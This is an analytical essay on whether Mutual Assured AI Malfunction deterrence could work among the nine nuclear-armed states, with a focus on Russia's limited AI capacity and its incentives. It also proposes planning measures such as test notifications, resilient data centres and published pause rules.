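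Stopping would make sense for the developer only if sabotage were more than 80% likely to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage would still force the developer to spend money on defence and might push it towards less dangerous methods. They add that a developer that continued despite several warnings would reveal its intentions. These replies make a good case that MAIM could slow a project, but a much weaker one that it could stop a determined government.

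The threat of sabotage is hardly mutual between the United States and Russia, because Russia has no frontier AI project to sabotage. The United States would have to retaliate against something else, such as Russia's power grid or armed forces, so even a small Russian attack on a data centre could spread into an unrelated conflict.

### Would the threat work?

Nuclear weapons are much better at preventing an invasion than at forcing another country to change its policies. Fearon notes that North Korea's small arsenal protects it from conquest, while America's enormous one has failed to make North Korea give up its bombs. By the same logic, Russia could probably deter an AI-equipped army from invading but would struggle to make American companies stop training models.

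A weaker state can still win a nuclear confrontation if it cares more about the outcome. Fearon compares a war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, where strength usually decides the result, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, where each side bids by accepting a greater risk of destruction. Russian leaders who expected their country to lose its independence might accept a very high risk. But American leaders would also care a great deal about AI, particularly if they thought China would overtake them while they paused.

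Russia's war in Ukraine gives some idea of what nuclear threats can achieve. Since 2022, Russian leaders have repeatedly hinted at using nuclear weapons. The United States and its allies delayed some military aid, but eventually supplied tanks, fighter jets and long-range missiles. A similar threat against an AI project might also cause only a delay. But in a close race, a delay of a few months could help whoever was behind.

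Sabotage is more plausible because it costs less and may remain secret. But Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. An attacker would therefore want to stay below that threshold, and an attack that small would probably do little lasting harm. Damaging one of the many very large AI sites wouldn't stop American AI development.

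A spoiler's threat might speed up AI development. Officials could move a project into secret military sites and cut its safety testing to finish before the next attack. The spoiler would then have less time to respond to the same danger and less information about it.

### From two nuclear powers to nine

MAIM is easiest to imagine between the United States and China, but nine states have nuclear weapons, which makes 36 pairs of potential rivals. Most of those pairs matter little to AI, since North Korea and Israel, for instance, are unlikely to threaten each other's data centres. The larger problem is that governments may set different red lines and differ in how well their spies can detect violations.

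A mistaken attack on an AI project becomes more likely as more states monitor it. If Russia, North Korea, Pakistan, India and Israel each had an independent 1% chance per year of attacking a project because of a false alarm, the chance of at least one attack over five years would be about 22%. The 1% is invented and probably too high for some of them, but the risk grows with each additional state, so a safeguard that seems adequate with one rival may not be enough with five.

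Sabotage is also harder to attribute when more states could be responsible. If Russian agents set fire to an American data centre, Washington might blame China. Russia could even hope for this, because a quarrel between the two leading AI powers would slow both.

Concessions or punishments aimed at one state can affect another. In Rwanda, the United Nations threatened to withdraw its peacekeepers unless President Juvénal Habyarimana carried out a peace agreement. According to Stedman, the threat put pressure on Habyarimana but encouraged extremists outside the agreement, who wanted the peacekeepers gone. An American promise to share advanced AI with India might likewise win India's support for a treaty while frightening Pakistan.

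Britain and France are American allies and have little reason to threaten American projects. The table compares the other five nuclear powers outside the United States and China. Its warhead numbers are rough public estimates.

| State | Warheads | Likely motive | Main means | Dependence on a patron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,300 | Remain America's nuclear equal | A large nuclear force, hackers, sabotage abroad | Needs Chinese trade and electronics, but not Chinese protection |
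| North Korea | 50 | Keep the Kim family in power | A small nuclear force, and hackers experienced in theft | Relies on China for most trade, and on Russia for growing support |
| Pakistan | 170 | Avoid falling behind India | Missiles that can reach India but not the United States | Buys most of its weapons from China |
| India | 180 | Keep up with China and avoid exclusion from a deal | Diplomatic weight, a large software industry | None, though it buys American chips |
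| Israel | 90, undeclared | Keep dangerous AI from hostile neighbours | Skilled hackers and spies | Relies heavily on the United States |

North Korea is the state most threatened by better targeting, but it also has the least to gain from starting a nuclear crisis, so it would more plausibly steal an AI model. Pakistan fears India more than American superintelligence, so it might threaten an Indian military AI project but not the United States. India would probably object by refusing to sign a treaty.

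Israel has the clearest record of preventive attacks. It bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and attacked Iran's nuclear programme in 2025. None of these countries had nuclear weapons, so these cases are weak evidence of whether Israel would attack a nuclear-armed state's data centres. But they suggest that a government will sometimes use force to stop a dangerous technology before it is finished.

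### Why Russia matters most

Russia's main AI developers are Sberbank, a state-controlled bank, and Yandex, a technology company. Both have useful Russian-language models, but neither is close to the frontier. In 2021, Yandex's three largest supercomputers had about 3,800 Nvidia A100 chips, equivalent to roughly 1,200 H100s. Training Grok 4 on these supercomputers would have taken about 26 years, assuming half a quadrillion useful calculations per second for each H100 equivalent.

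Russian companies have probably obtained more chips since then, but even with 50 times as many, they would have had only about 0.4% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. American and European sanctions have restricted legal sales since 2022, so companies rely on indirect imports. Russia has also lost skilled people. In December 2022, its digital minister said that about 100,000 IT specialists had left the country that year.

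China can make up for some of this weakness. Russians can download Chinese open models, and at the end of 2024 Putin told the government and Sberbank to cooperate with China on AI. This should help Russia use AI in its drones and hacking operations, but it doesn't give Russia a frontier laboratory. China needs its best chips at home and has little reason to create another competitor on its border.

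A Chinese superintelligence could threaten Russia as much as an American one. But Russia depends on Chinese trade, which would make it harder to object to China's projects, so it would more likely threaten American ones. Beijing might quietly welcome Russian sabotage if the United States were ahead, but would have good reason to restrain Moscow if it had agreed with Washington to limit AI. In November 2022, while Russia was hinting at nuclear use in Ukraine, Xi publicly opposed the use of nuclear weapons and threats to use them. Patrons such as China can therefore apply some pressure, although nobody outside the Russian leadership knows how much Xi's words mattered.

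*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by the creators of MAIM, argues that Putin has little chance of getting superintelligence first but would not stand by while the United States gained a monopoly on power. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI programme might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. Starting a nuclear war seems a very bad way to preserve the Russian state, since it would risk immediate destruction to avoid a defeat that might never come. Theft and covert sabotage are much more likely.

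A frightened Russia might also hand more of its nuclear launch decisions to machines, and a faulty sensor could then start a war that nobody intended. The Soviet Union built a system known as the "dead hand" to help launch its missiles if an attack killed its leaders. Rendall and colleagues argue that this kind of automation may appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Russia could automate further without issuing a threat or sabotaging an American data centre.

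### Planning value

The United States and China need to decide what to tell other nuclear powers before an AI project alarms them. They could announce any large test that connects AI to missile defence, submarine tracking or nuclear command. Washington and Moscow already notify each other before launching long-range missiles, under a 1988 agreement. A notice would stop a planned test from looking like preparation for an attack, though it wouldn't prove that the project was harmless.

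Reassurance needs to include something that other states can check. A limit on missile interceptors would be more convincing than a promise never to use AI against Russian submarines, because rivals can count many kinds of interceptor but can't easily verify the promise. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends mutual restraint and assurance as alternatives to threats of preventive war. As a first step, officials could avoid telling voters that AI will give their country permanent power over everyone else.

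If AI data centres became impossible to damage or spy on, a rival could lose its milder options and panic. But better locks, backup power and separate copies of important data can strengthen defences against small attacks without necessarily making a site safe from missiles. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should make AI development resilient enough to survive a crisis, so that attacking it looks less worthwhile.

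Spare transformers are a good example. If lost operation costs as much as the Carnegie Endowment estimates for construction delays, a year's outage at a 1-gigawatt site could cost about $5 billion. Suppose, using invented figures for the cost and repair times, that $100 million of spares shortened the outage from a year to two months. That would save about $4.2 billion, so the spares would be worth buying if the chance of such an outage were above about 2.4%. They would be just as useful after a storm.

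A large AI project also needs a plan for responding to a nuclear threat. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes that a government-run project have a geopolitics division with prepared responses to military threats, theft and other emergencies. If Moscow privately warned that it would treat the next training run as an attack, the division should already know who can authenticate the message, who can pause the run and which facts the government could safely share.

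A state developing advanced AI should know what would justify a pause. Pausing in response to every nuclear threat would invite more threats, but refusing to discuss a genuine misunderstanding could be disastrous. A published rule might allow a pause of a few days if another state presents specific evidence that an AI system endangers its nuclear forces. An exercise could test the rule by giving the developing state's officials an ambiguous warning and incomplete intelligence, while another team plays Russia and tries to win.

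The most useful early warning sign would be a change in Russia's nuclear doctrine that listed AI projects among the dangers Russia wants to deter. Missile submarines leaving port in unusual numbers would be a later and much more urgent sign. Ordinary hacking of AI companies is a weak sign, because states will try to steal valuable technology whether or not they fear for their nuclear deterrent.

Russia should have a seat in negotiations about AI and nuclear forces, but it doesn't need a veto over every AI rule. Negotiators can use Stedman's types of spoiler to decide how to respond to its demands. If Russia mainly wants to protect its deterrent, they can address that demand directly. If it keeps adding unrelated demands, such as concessions in Ukraine, they should make each benefit depend on continued good behaviour and be ready to proceed without Russia.

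The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, including Russia and China, already have a forum for discussing nuclear risks. They could put AI and missile warning systems on its agenda before they agree on anything larger. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea aren't members, so the United States and China would have to divide the task of talking to them. China is better placed to talk to North Korea and Pakistan, and the United States to Israel and India.
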